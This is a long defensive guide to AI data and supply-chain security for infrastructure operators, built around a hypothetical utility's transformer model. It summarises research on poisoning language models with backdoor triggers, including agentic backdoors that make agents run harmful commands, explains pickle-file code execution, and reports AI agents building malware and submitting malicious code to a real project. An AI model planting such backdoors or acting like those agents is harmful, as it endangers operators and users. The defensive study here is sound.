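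An append-only log lets people add entries but not alter or delete old ones, so the original reading remains even if someone later enters a different value. An intruder with write permission can still add false entries. Access control limits who has that permission, but it doesn't stop an intruder who uses an administrator's stolen password.

A provenance record combines these into a history of each dataset, showing which sensors supplied it, which version of the code cleaned it and who approved each change. It is most useful after an incident. If the company discovers that an intruder controlled one substation from March to June, it can use the record to find which models were trained on the substation's data from those months.

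None of these controls can show that a reading was originally correct. If the controller signs 61 °C and someone changes the stored value to 51 °C, the signature no longer matches. But if someone tampers with the sensor so that it reports 51 °C, the controller signs that value and every later check passes. Signing in the substation is better than signing at export because it leaves fewer steps unprotected, but it still cannot protect the measurement, which happens before signing.

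Early signing also increases the amount of data. The smallest signature under FIPS 204, the US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, takes up 2,420 bytes, far more than a temperature reading. Signing all 87.6 million readings separately would add about 212 gigabytes. Signing each transformer's readings once a day would add about 9 gigabytes, and the company would still know which day's data someone had changed. Many old controllers can't sign data, so a newer device in the substation would have to do it for them.

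### The joint guidance on AI data security

The most detailed official advice on these controls is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is voluntary, and its intended readers include infrastructure operators. Its ten general practices are to use reliable sources and record provenance, verify integrity with hashes, sign revisions, use trusted computing infrastructure, classify data and control access, encrypt data, store it securely, protect privacy, wipe old drives and keep reassessing the risks.

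Some of the instructions are specific enough to put in a contract. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version. Engineers should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

The guidance then covers three areas of risk, starting with the data supply chain. An operator is exposed to mistakes made by whoever collected its data and to attacks on them. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a stranger who takes over a lapsed address can change what later users download. The agencies put the cost of poisoning one such dataset at as little as $60. They advise publishers to attach a hash to every item and users to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, though a supplier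 can do this without ruling out undetected tampering.

The agencies recommend countering maliciously modified data by screening for anomalies, cleaning the data before every training run, combining several models and adding more clean data. Combining models helps only if their data comes from different sources.

The third area is drift. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes probably mean drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely mean an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to investigate first, but a poor way to rule out an attack. Drift can be abrupt, as in the guidance's example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A patient intruder can also make changes slowly, and retraining, the usual remedy for drift, then helps the intruder, as *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) points out.

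### How much poison a language model needs

The advice to add clean data assumes that it will "outnumber" the poison. An experiment published five months later casts doubt on this for language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

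A hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. The team found the same pattern when it trained finished models further on new examples, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

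Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice. The team didn't test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects them. That argument is weaker for a plant that retrains every month, since the attacker can try again each time.

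Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a harmful command. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text and kept all later training clean. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, their largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure for the smallest model (0.6 billion) was 13.1 per cent. With a rare trigger that an attacker has to insert, the largest model's figure was only 10.5 per cent.

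The dose was also much larger. At 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens (word fragments), the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of requests in a single training run. Souly's 250 documents contained a similar amount, 420,000 tokens. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may therefore have very little effect when the attacker wants a harmful action.

It is also not settled whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how strongly poisoned online discussions shifted a model's preference between two answers. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. The two studies cover different behaviours and mostly different model sizes, so the results of one do not disprove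 those of the other.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on digits, 500 of which had a white patch and a false label. The classifier gave that false label to 9.8 per cent of patched digits of other kinds. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, this rose to 60.5 per cent. Their explanation is that the model learns from the contrast with the clean examples that the patch determines the label. Unrelated clean data mostly lacked this effect. The experiments used small models and poison made by the researchers, but they undermine the common procedure of testing a new batch of data alone, finding it harmless and then merging it with years of similar data. This procedure does not test the model trained on the combined data, which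 is the one the operator will use.

### Models that learn from measurements

Few operators train language models from scratch, so studies on plant data are more relevant to them. Ozbek and colleagues tested 11 anomaly detectors on records from a water-treatment testbed. Such detectors train only on normal operation, so the team added attack records to the training data, as might happen if someone forgot to label them.

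| Detector | F1 score, clean training data | Largest fall in any test | Attacks missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor, which compares nearby readings | 0.88 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Principal component analysis, a simple linear method | 0.81 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Isolation forest, which uses random splits of the data | 0.73 | 0.00 | 42% |

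The neural network had the best score on clean data, but contamination equal to 1 per cent of the clean training data cut that score in half. The scores of four simpler methods barely changed even at 10 per cent. One of them, isolation forest, already missed 42 per cent of attacks when trained on clean data, so its score had less room to fall. Principal component analysis looks like the better compromise here, at least where an operator can't be sure its training data is clean.

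Small random errors added to normal readings did little harm, but the study tested only one size of error. It also used a single dataset and chose the contaminating records by simple rules, so a skilled attacker might do more damage. The study used clean test data, and an operator with an equally clean test set would have noticed the neural network's collapse. This is a strong reason to set some trusted data aside and never retrain on it.

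Load forecasting models have similar weaknesses. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes a study in which altering the load data, the temperatures or both could mislead a forecasting model, even with detectors in place. The temperatures often come from outside the company. Chen and Tan (2019) showed in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* that false temperatures from an online weather service could push forecasts in either direction. They studied a model already in use, but if a company stores the weather feed and retrains on it, the false temperatures also become training data.

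Defences for forecasting models have improved in 2026. *TimeGuard* (2026) trains each channel (one sensor's series of readings) on the data that seems most reliable, and needs no extra clean data. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that an attacker has to teach the model the false forecast, so the same departure from normal must recur in the training data. The method looks for patterns that recur more often than the time of day would explain. It then replaces a suspicious channel's target values (those the model learns to predict) with estimates from the other channels.

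They tested this on traffic, weather and electricity data. They measured the attack's success as the share of forecasts that landed closer to the attacker's target than to the truth, minus the same share without the trigger. This measure fell from as much as 0.998 to at most 0.096. The method found 99.8 per cent of the attacked channels in the main tests, but it can raise many false alarms, and in one test on weather data it flagged 9 of the 15 clean channels. It assumes that most channels have not been tampered with, so it would offer little protection against an intruder who controlled the whole historian.

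The number of poisoned documents in Souly's experiment doesn't carry over to these models, because a large language model can memorise a rare phrase and a simple linear detector lacks the capacity to. Two broader findings do carry over: a small percentage of bad data is not necessarily safe, and good results on clean data are weak evidence of resistance to poisoning. Even the detector study is only indirect evidence for the transformer ranking, which learns from 40 labelled failures rather than from data on normal operation.

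### False measurements that agree with one another

Grid operators have checked measurements against physics for decades. They can't measure everything, so they use state estimation software, which finds the voltages and power flows that best fit all the readings. There are more readings than unknowns, so a wrong one usually conflicts with the others. If 100 amperes flow into a junction and meters show 60 and 40 leaving it, the readings fit. If a faulty meter shows 50 instead of 60, 10 amperes are unaccounted for, and the software can reject the reading.

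In 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that false readings can pass this check if they agree with one another and together describe a physically possible state of the grid. In the example, readings of 50 and 40 leaving would look normal if the incoming meter showed 90. The attacker needs control of enough meters and good knowledge of the network, which makes this much harder than falsifying a single reading. But a model later trained on the accepted readings will learn from a grid state that never occurred.

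Researchers have since proposed several remedies. Operators can protect a well-chosen group of meters so that any false set of readings would conflict with theirs. In the simplified model behind the original finding, this requires at least as many protected measurements as there are unknowns, which is expensive on a large grid. Operators can also add precisely timed instruments that report through a separate system, compare each estimate with a forecast, or make small deliberate changes to the grid's electrical properties so that an attacker's knowledge of them becomes outdated. Comparing with a forecast is the cheapest of these, but it is unreliable if the forecasting model was trained on false data.

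The transformer company can apply the same idea on a small scale. A transformer that carries a heavy load gets hot, so if an intruder lowers the recorded load but can't alter the oil-temperature readings, the transformer will seem too hot for the recorded load.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Main cost | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Equipment and site visits | Strong reasoning from state estimation, if the sensors really are separate | An intruder who reaches both sensors |
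| Physical-consistency checks | Engineers' time to write the rules | Long use against faulty meters; a proven blind spot | False values that agree |
| Outlier filtering | Very little | Weak alone: a load forecaster remained vulnerable with detectors in place | False values within the normal range |
| Robust training | Specialist work, and sometimes lower accuracy | Good results on public datasets and one testbed | Attacks on most channels at once |
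| Quarantine of new data | Delay before the model learns new conditions | Sound reasoning, but few direct tests | Changes slower than the quarantine, and hidden triggers |

Of the defences in the table, only independent sensors provide new information about the equipment. The company can't afford a second sensor on every transformer, but it could put them on 50 chosen at random and keep the choice secret. If an intruder falsified the readings of 200 transformers, the chance that none of those 200 had a second sensor is about 0.5 per cent. If the intruder falsified only 10, the chance is about 78 per cent. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch widespread tampering but not a targeted attack, for which fixed inspections remain the better protection.

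Any operator has the resources to quarantine new data. The company would keep each month's readings separate, train one model with them and one without, and compare both on the trusted test set. It should test the combined data because of what Clarke and colleagues found. If the new model ranks some transformers very differently, an engineer should find out why before anyone uses the model.

### How filtering can delete the failures

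Outlier filtering could be worse than doing nothing for the transformer model, although it takes little effort and may be adequate for an office dataset. Suppose the company deletes the most extreme 0.01 per cent of its readings, or 8,760. Because of the gaps, it has only 1,344 readings from the last 48 hours before failures. If 1,000 of those are among the deleted readings, the company loses 74 per cent of its late warning signs.

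Replacing suspicious values has the same drawback. The other channels can give a good estimate of ordinary electricity demand, but an estimate based on healthy neighbouring transformers will make a failing one look healthy.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically, though for language models rather than equipment faults. In its model, rare examples carry useful information. A looser cut-off keeps more of that information but gives poisoned examples more influence, and the best cut-off becomes stricter as the share of poisoned examples rises. An operator doesn't know that share, so it can't calculate the best cut-off for its own data.

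The filter should therefore only flag readings, and a person should judge them against other evidence. If an extreme temperature comes shortly before a failure, and the repair file contains photographs of a burnt winding, the reading should stay. If there was no failure, no repair and no alarm from any other instrument, the company has reason to suspect the sensor or an intruder.

### Keeping plant data secret

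Pooled readings are more useful to a thief than scattered ones. Five years of loads from 2,000 transformers show which substations run close to their limits and when. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers attackers who train their own model on a plant's data to prepare interference that is hard to notice. Keeping the data secret also supports the plausibility checks, because an attacker must know the network to forge readings that agree with one another.

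The remedy in that study is for the owner to add small, carefully chosen distortions to the data, so that any model a thief trains on it makes unreliable predictions. The idea is ingenious but risky, because the owner's engineers still need the true values. If someone confuses the two copies, the company will be using distorted data itself, so ordinary precautions should come first.

NSA recommends encrypting data in storage and in transit, though encryption doesn't stop a thief who logs in as an authorised user. NSA also recommends giving a model's output the same classification as its input. For the electricity company, this means protecting the ranked list as carefully as the readings. Engineers can replace substation names with codes and leave out locations that the model doesn't need. The codes don't fully hide a substation's identity, because one beside a stadium has a recognisable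 load on match days.

Data can also leak through routine use of AI. Thapa and colleagues warn that grid layouts, configurations, procedures and even passwords may leak if they enter a language model's training data, document store or logs. Staff can also leak this information by pasting a fault report into an unapproved public chatbot. An operator is more likely to prevent this by providing an approved tool than by a ban alone, because engineers will still need answers.

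Some measures that protect secrecy weaken integrity. In federated learning, which NSA suggests to limit data sharing, several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own readings. No single theft then exposes everything, and *Data Poisoning* notes that one contaminated participant has less influence. But the review adds that attackers have more places to interfere, because a compromised participant can send poisoned updates and the others can't inspect the readings behind them. A provenance record also reveals sensitive details, since it lists every sensor, connection and responsible employee, so the company should restrict access to it as strictly as to the data it describes.

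## Choose software, models and suppliers that can be trusted

The electricity company can keep a provenance record for its own data, but most of its AI system comes from outside. It downloaded the pretrained model, and the software that runs the model comes from dozens of projects run by people its engineers have never met. Malicious code in any of these could reach the company's network without an intruder having to access the historian.

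### What to check, and in what order

ASD's ACSC, NSA and six other agencies divide the AI supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and outside services, in guidance they last updated in March 2026. Each part has its own risks:

- **Datasets** may already contain poison when they arrive, which a matching hash wouldn't reveal.
- **Pretrained models** can have altered weights, and some file formats can also carry malicious code.
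- **Libraries** are ready-made code that other programs use. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious one under a name that resembles a popular one.
- **Hardware** for AI, such as graphics processors, needs drivers and firmware that may have flaws of their own.
- **Cloud services** expose the operator to the provider's mistakes and to those of the provider's suppliers.

An operator can deal with all of them in five steps:

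1. List every component, with its version and maker.
2. Verify that each file came from that maker and hasn't changed since.
3. Assess the supplier's security practices, its record and its own suppliers.
4. Write the requirements into the contract before buying.
5. Watch for newly discovered flaws, and repeat the earlier steps at every update.

The other steps depend on the first, because an operator can't check a component it doesn't know it has.

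### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, the components inside those, and so on. In 2026 CISA and 17 partner organisations updated the minimum contents of an SBOM, which dated from 2021, and there are now 17 required fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm.

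The 2021 edition called for a list of only the top-level components, while the new one calls for all of them. Under the new edition, list authors must also say whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. A supplier that writes "unknown" may be honest about an old library, but "withheld" is a reason to ask questions. Every new version of the software needs a new list.

CISA names two widely used formats for listing software components: SPDX, which grew out of work on software licences, and CycloneDX, which grew out of work on security. Software tools can read both, so an operator should accept either. The choice between them matters less than avoiding a PDF, because staff are unlikely to search hundreds of entries by hand each time a flaw is found.

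For AI, an ordinary SBOM has a serious gap. CISA's minimum lets authors leave out files that aren't code, and model weights are usually stored as plain numbers. A supplier could therefore list every library in its product and omit the model. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of additional elements for AI in May to deal with this. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

- The document itself: author, version, date and signature.
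- The whole system: its components, how data flows between them, and whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve the model.
- Each model: its producer, hash, training methods, known limitations, and the earlier model from which it descends.
- Each dataset: its origin, labelling, statistical properties and sensitivity.
- The infrastructure: supporting software and, if one exists, a hardware bill of materials.
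- Security: the controls in place, certifications, and where to find known flaws.
- Performance: measures such as uptime and resistance to manipulation.

The document is voluntary, though the law firm Morgan Lewis expects it to help organisations meet some obligations under the AI Act (Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026)). The working group considered adding a field for a system's degree of autonomy but decided against it. Operators should add one themselves, because the requirements for a model depend heavily on whether it advises or controls. The working group accepts that a list alone is not enough and that operators must connect it to tools that search for vulnerabilities. Thapa and colleagues describe these tools as still immature for AI, which limits how completely operators can trace what their systems depend on.

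### The inventory for the transformer example

Suppose the company's engineers chose eight libraries, which in turn installed 112 others. They also rent cloud computers for training. A shortened inventory might look like this:

| Component | Origin | Proof of integrity | Known gaps | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | A university group, through a public repository | Hash but no signature | Training data described only as "utility sensor readings" | Use the safest file format and test it as an unknown |
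| 120 libraries | Public package repository | A hash for each | Five have no identifiable producer | Fix all versions; replace or review the five |
| 87.6 million readings | The company's historian | Daily signatures | Missing hours before failures | Use with the list of gaps |
| Failure records | Repair crews' files | Two people approve each change | Some causes of failure remain unclear | Keep the original files |
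| Weather feed | An online service | Encrypted connection only | The provider can revise old values | Store copies and compare them with the company's thermometers |
| Server and graphics processor | A named manufacturer | Signed firmware | No hardware bill of materials | Allow only signed firmware to start |
| Cloud computers | A large provider | The provider's audit report | Subcontractors unknown | Upload coded substation names only |

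A free tool can list the 120 libraries in minutes. The rows for the model and the datasets take longer because somebody has to read documentation and write to the university. The company immediately learned from the completed list that it was using five libraries without an identifiable producer, any of which could read the same files as the model.

When researchers announce a flaw in a library, the company can also search the inventory for that library's name and version. A match doesn't always mean danger, because the program may never use the faulty part. Suppliers can state this in a machine-readable advisory, for which CISA mentions two formats, VEX and CSAF. Without such advisories, a small team could spend weeks replacing components that pose no threat.

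### Why opening a model file can run a program

The company first had to choose a file format for the pretrained model. Many models use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python runs them when someone opens the file. These instructions can import a function by name and run it with values from the file. A legitimate file uses them to rebuild a table of weights, but an attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands. The attacker's command then runs as the file is opened, before the model makes any predictions.

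A Safetensors file, by contrast, has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or running a function. GGUF, a common format for language models, also restricts files to predefined kinds of data.

Pickle seems to be in decline. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, contained it in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The first figure includes repositories of every age, so the real decline is smaller than it looks. The newer repositories still contained 9,544 pickle models, including some from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI.

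Each way of opening pickle files more safely has drawbacks. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 15.4 per cent contained a model that this loader would reject. Some library developers switch the restriction off so that their models will load.

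Scanners inspect a file without opening it. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models, enough that engineers may start to ignore its warnings. The researchers' own scanner found all 92 malicious models in a larger test and wrongly flagged only 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. However, they assembled the test set themselves, and an attacker who studies the scanner may find a trick that the set doesn't contain.

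Refusing pickle files is simpler, and the joint supply-chain guidance says that secure formats rarely have significant downsides. If the university offers no Safetensors version, the company can convert the file once on a computer with no network connection and then delete the original.

A safe format protects only against code in the weights file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog discovered. On 24 November 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published a fake language model. The model's configuration file directed the loading software to Python programs in the same repository, so anyone who allowed custom code would have run a password stealer before loading any weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for the account's second fake model, which had no weights.

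The site took down all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. An AI agent had built the malware and leaked its own keys by testing it on its own machine. Leaving the custom code setting switched off would have been enough to protect a user. If a model needs custom code to work, an engineer should read that code before it is run.

### Signatures on models

The university's model came with a hash but no signature, so the company can tell whether the download matches the repository's copy but not whether the university made it. Model signing lets users check who made a model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in the model and lists the file paths and hashes. The developer then signs the list. A user's computer recalculates the hashes, and the check fails if any file has changed, including the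 configuration.

The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise an attacker could sign a malicious model with their own key, and the signature would be valid.

Adoption of model signing is growing. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and Google's Kaggle has worked on building the same system into its model collection. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports several kinds of key, including an ordinary public-private key pair. A key pair suits a plant with no internet connection, because the operator can install the public key once and check signatures offline.

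A Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF advises signing a model after training and verifying it every time it is used. Although the university didn't sign the model, the company can test the download, sign the approved copy with its own key and have the server check that signature at every start. This check would reveal later changes to the file, but it gives no protection if the file was already malicious when downloaded.

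### Build provenance

A signature shows who released a file, and build provenance shows how that person or organisation made it. For software, the main scheme is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"). SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

| Level | What the software's maker does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Publishes a record of how it built the package | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong source code; the record is easy to forge |
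| L2 | Builds on a hosted service that signs the record | Changes after the build |
| L3 | Uses a hardened service that isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from it | Changes during the build, and most misuse of stolen upload passwords |

The levels only help an operator if somebody checks the record before the operator installs the software. The record also describes only the build, not the quality of the source code, so an attacker who gets malicious code into the official source can still obtain an accurate L3 record for it. SLSA version 1.2 therefore has a separate track for source code, with requirements for its history and for technical controls on changes.

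A model's training run is the equivalent of a software build, and a useful record of it would name the data, code and settings. Few public models have such a record. The company should at least keep one for its own training, on systems it protects as carefully as it would expect a supplier to.

### Compromises of AI tools in 2026

LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many language models through one interface, was compromised twice in 2026. Different controls would have stopped each compromise.

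The first began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran each time they built their software. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March as part of a campaign that spread through several projects, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* found that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version. It therefore picked up the malicious version, which stole the password-like token for publishing on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

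On 24 March the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The second ran every time Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the first version to 10:39 UTC. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, researchers discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38. They found it by luck, because a bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself until a researcher's computer crashed.

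Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at 3.4 million a day, or about 425,000 in three hours. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because many systems install a fixed older version. Xygeni's estimate of 5.5 hours of exposure includes the time between PyPI blocking the files and deleting them.

Pinning Trivy's version would have protected LiteLLM, and pinning LiteLLM's version and hash would have protected its users. Checking for L3 provenance should also have worked, since the attackers uploaded the files with a stolen token without putting them through the official build. A bill of materials would probably not have helped beforehand, because it lists LiteLLM's components and wouldn't normally include Trivy, which was a tool the developers ran.

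The second compromise came in October. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces it to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. The attackers used the key to steal access tokens for GitHub, which hosts the project's code. They then both submitted and approved malicious packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The resulting version, 1.107.0, stole passwords and could download further malicious code (*LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, The Hacker News, 2026).

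Build provenance would have been much less useful this time because the attackers had taken over the release process, so even an accurate record might have shown an official build. Revoking the key would have stopped them. Requiring two people to approve each release would have helped only if approval needed something the attackers couldn't steal remotely, such as a physical security key.

In November, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, within 33 minutes (Aikido, *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*). The releases ran whenever Python started and stole cloud passwords (The Hacker News, *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials*, 2026). Attackers also target model repositories. Hugging Face confirmed in July that it had been hit by an attack driven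 by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, 2026). In a test by the UK AI Security Institute the same month, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

The transformer company could have avoided the March attack, and probably the later ones, by waiting a week before installing any new release. Waiting costs no money, but it delays security fixes, and attackers now exploit known flaws quickly. Engineers therefore need a way to install an urgent fix early, after checking that the developers announced it.

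### Two meanings of "trusted"

Kaspersky advises operators to use only trusted software and third parties. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States because the Russian government could exert influence over the company. The department didn't have to show that any version contained malicious code. It based its decision on who the supplier was, and a customer who had inspected the software might have reached a different conclusion.

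Many governments decide which products and suppliers to trust by where they come from. Russia keeps a national register of domestic software, and its criteria mainly concern who owns the rights and how much of the revenue goes abroad. Other countries keep approved lists or exclude equipment makers from particular states. Certification is a related method, in which the operator relies on a laboratory or regulator instead of examining the product itself.

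The best argument for judging suppliers by origin is that they often keep power over a product after the sale. They can send updates, and examining the current version can't show what a later one will contain. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that foreign businesses may have to follow their governments' orders even against a customer's interests. A list of suppliers is also easy to use. A waterworks with one IT employee can check whether a supplier is on it, but can't analyse a million lines of code.

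The 2026 attacks show the weakness of this approach. Microsoft would be on almost any Western list of approved suppliers, yet the malicious packages appeared under its name. Domestic products often contain the same public libraries as foreign ones, so an operator that buys from a local company may still get the same code. Certificates also go out of date. If a certificate covers only one version, the operator may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate.

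Judging suppliers by evidence, wherever they are based, means relying on things that anyone can check, such as signatures, provenance and independent audits. In a reproducible build, several people compile the same source code separately and get identical files, which shows that nobody added anything during compilation. This works well for ordinary software but less well for models, because training usually involves randomness and large runs can give slightly different weights even with the same settings. A different hash therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

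Machine-checked proofs are the strongest kind of evidence that software has a given property. An engineer or an AI states the property precisely, and a small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, but AI models can now write some of these proofs, which should greatly reduce the work. Proofs that cover the libraries an operator uses can rule out whole classes of flaws that testing might miss.

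A proof covers only the stated property. For example, a proof that a library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. The malware in LiteLLM worked without a memory error, because the program did exactly what the attackers had written. Operators should therefore combine a proof with a hash to be sure they install the version the proof covers.

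In practice, many suppliers won't provide evidence that their products can be trusted. An operator can't rebuild a language model that runs only in the supplier's cloud, and an audit report covers only the state of the system on the day of the audit.

On balance, evidence is a better basis for trust than origin for anything an operator can store, check and run without the supplier. A government order can't alter a file with a fixed hash. Origin deserves more weight where the supplier keeps control, as with automatic updates, remote access and cloud services. Operators can therefore rely less on origin by buying products that work offline and installing updates only after checking them.

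### What to demand of suppliers

The joint guidance on operational technology, which is voluntary, gives operators a list of demands that fits this approach. CISA and ASD's ACSC want suppliers to:

- disclose in the contract what AI features a product contains and what they do;
- provide an SBOM, explain where the models come from and say where they run;
- warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
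- state whether they will train on the operator's data, where they store it, how it travels and how they encrypt it;
- say whether the product can run on the operator's premises, or without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud;
- let the operator decide when AI features are on or off.

For cloud services, the guidance adds clauses on access, incident response and audits. It also accepts proof that the supplier has carried out regular security audits, which is more realistic than expecting each customer to do its own. The supply-chain guidance from NSA and its partners suggests continuity requirements too, so the operator knows what happens if the service stops.

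The warning about improper advice is the most unusual item, because ordinary disclosure rules cover only flaws that an attacker could exploit. A model that misses overheating in one make of transformer may have no such flaw, so without this clause the supplier might not think it had anything to report.

Suppliers can easily claim to meet some of these demands without doing so. For example, a supplier may say that a controller works without the internet when it stops after a few days offline because its licence check fails. The operator can check this by disconnecting the controller for a month during acceptance testing. The operator should also switch the AI off and confirm that the equipment still does its basic job. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before an update adds AI to a product that had none, since otherwise the original disclosure will soon be out of date.

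### What a small utility can obtain

A utility with 5,000 customers has little influence over a multinational supplier. Thapa and colleagues observe that infrastructure operators frequently depend on AI components that suppliers control, and have limited information about where those components come from. EU law will help only partly, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't oblige manufacturers to give every customer a software bill of materials (SBOM), so the utility still has to ask for one.

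The following expectations are judgements and will vary between products:

| Demand | What a small utility can expect | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI features | Usually obtainable | Choose another product |
| SBOM | Often available for new products, rarely for old ones | Scan the software with a free tool |
| Work without a connection | Common for controllers, rare for large language models | Use the service only on exported data |
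| Switch for AI features | Obtainable if the product already has one | Keep a conventional controller as a fallback |
| Audit | A copy of an existing report, but no right to inspect | Share the cost of an assessment with other utilities |
| Training data and weights | Very unlikely from a commercial supplier | Treat the model as unknown and limit what it can affect |

The utility doesn't need the supplier's consent to pin software versions, refuse pickle files, leave custom code disabled or wait before installing updates. These steps require some skill, but they would have prevented most of the harm in the cases above. Utilities can also question a supplier together. A supplier that ignores one waterworks may answer if 40 send the same questions and plan to buy the same controller.

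### What provenance cannot prove

Even if the university signs its model, publishes it in Safetensors and supplies the company with a complete bill of materials, and every library has L3 provenance, the model could still miss half the failures in rural districts. Someone could also have poisoned the training data, creating a backdoor that the university never noticed, and all the signatures would still be valid.

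In their criterion for supply-chain assurance, Thapa and colleagues state that signatures, secure registries and AI bills of materials establish where a component came from, whether it has changed and what it depends on, but do not by themselves prove that it will behave safely under the conditions in which infrastructure operates. They therefore also call for tests of the model's behaviour, limits on its deployment, monitoring, a way to return to an earlier version and a plan for incidents.

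## Look for hidden behaviour in a model

Kaspersky recommends checking every model for undeclared functions to find backdoors and other hidden behaviour, but gives no method. The established method was designed for ordinary software, and only part of it works on a model.

### What examiners do with ordinary software

Russian certification rules from 1999 define an undeclared function as one that the documentation leaves out or misdescribes, and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. To look for one, an examiner obtains the source code and confirms that it compiles into the program the supplier delivered. The examiner then tries to match each part of the code to a documented function, and runs the program to see which parts are active. Any code without a documented function needs an explanation.

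Suppose a billing program gives administrator rights to anyone who types a certain 20-character password. Nobody would guess the password by chance, but the program must contain an instruction that checks for it, and an examiner can read that instruction however rarely it runs.

A model's weights contain no such instructions. If the ranking model has a million weights, nearly all of them may contribute to every prediction, so there is no unused part to investigate. A single weight, such as 0.0372, means nothing by itself. The company can still examine the ordinary code around the model, such as the programs that load it and prepare the readings.

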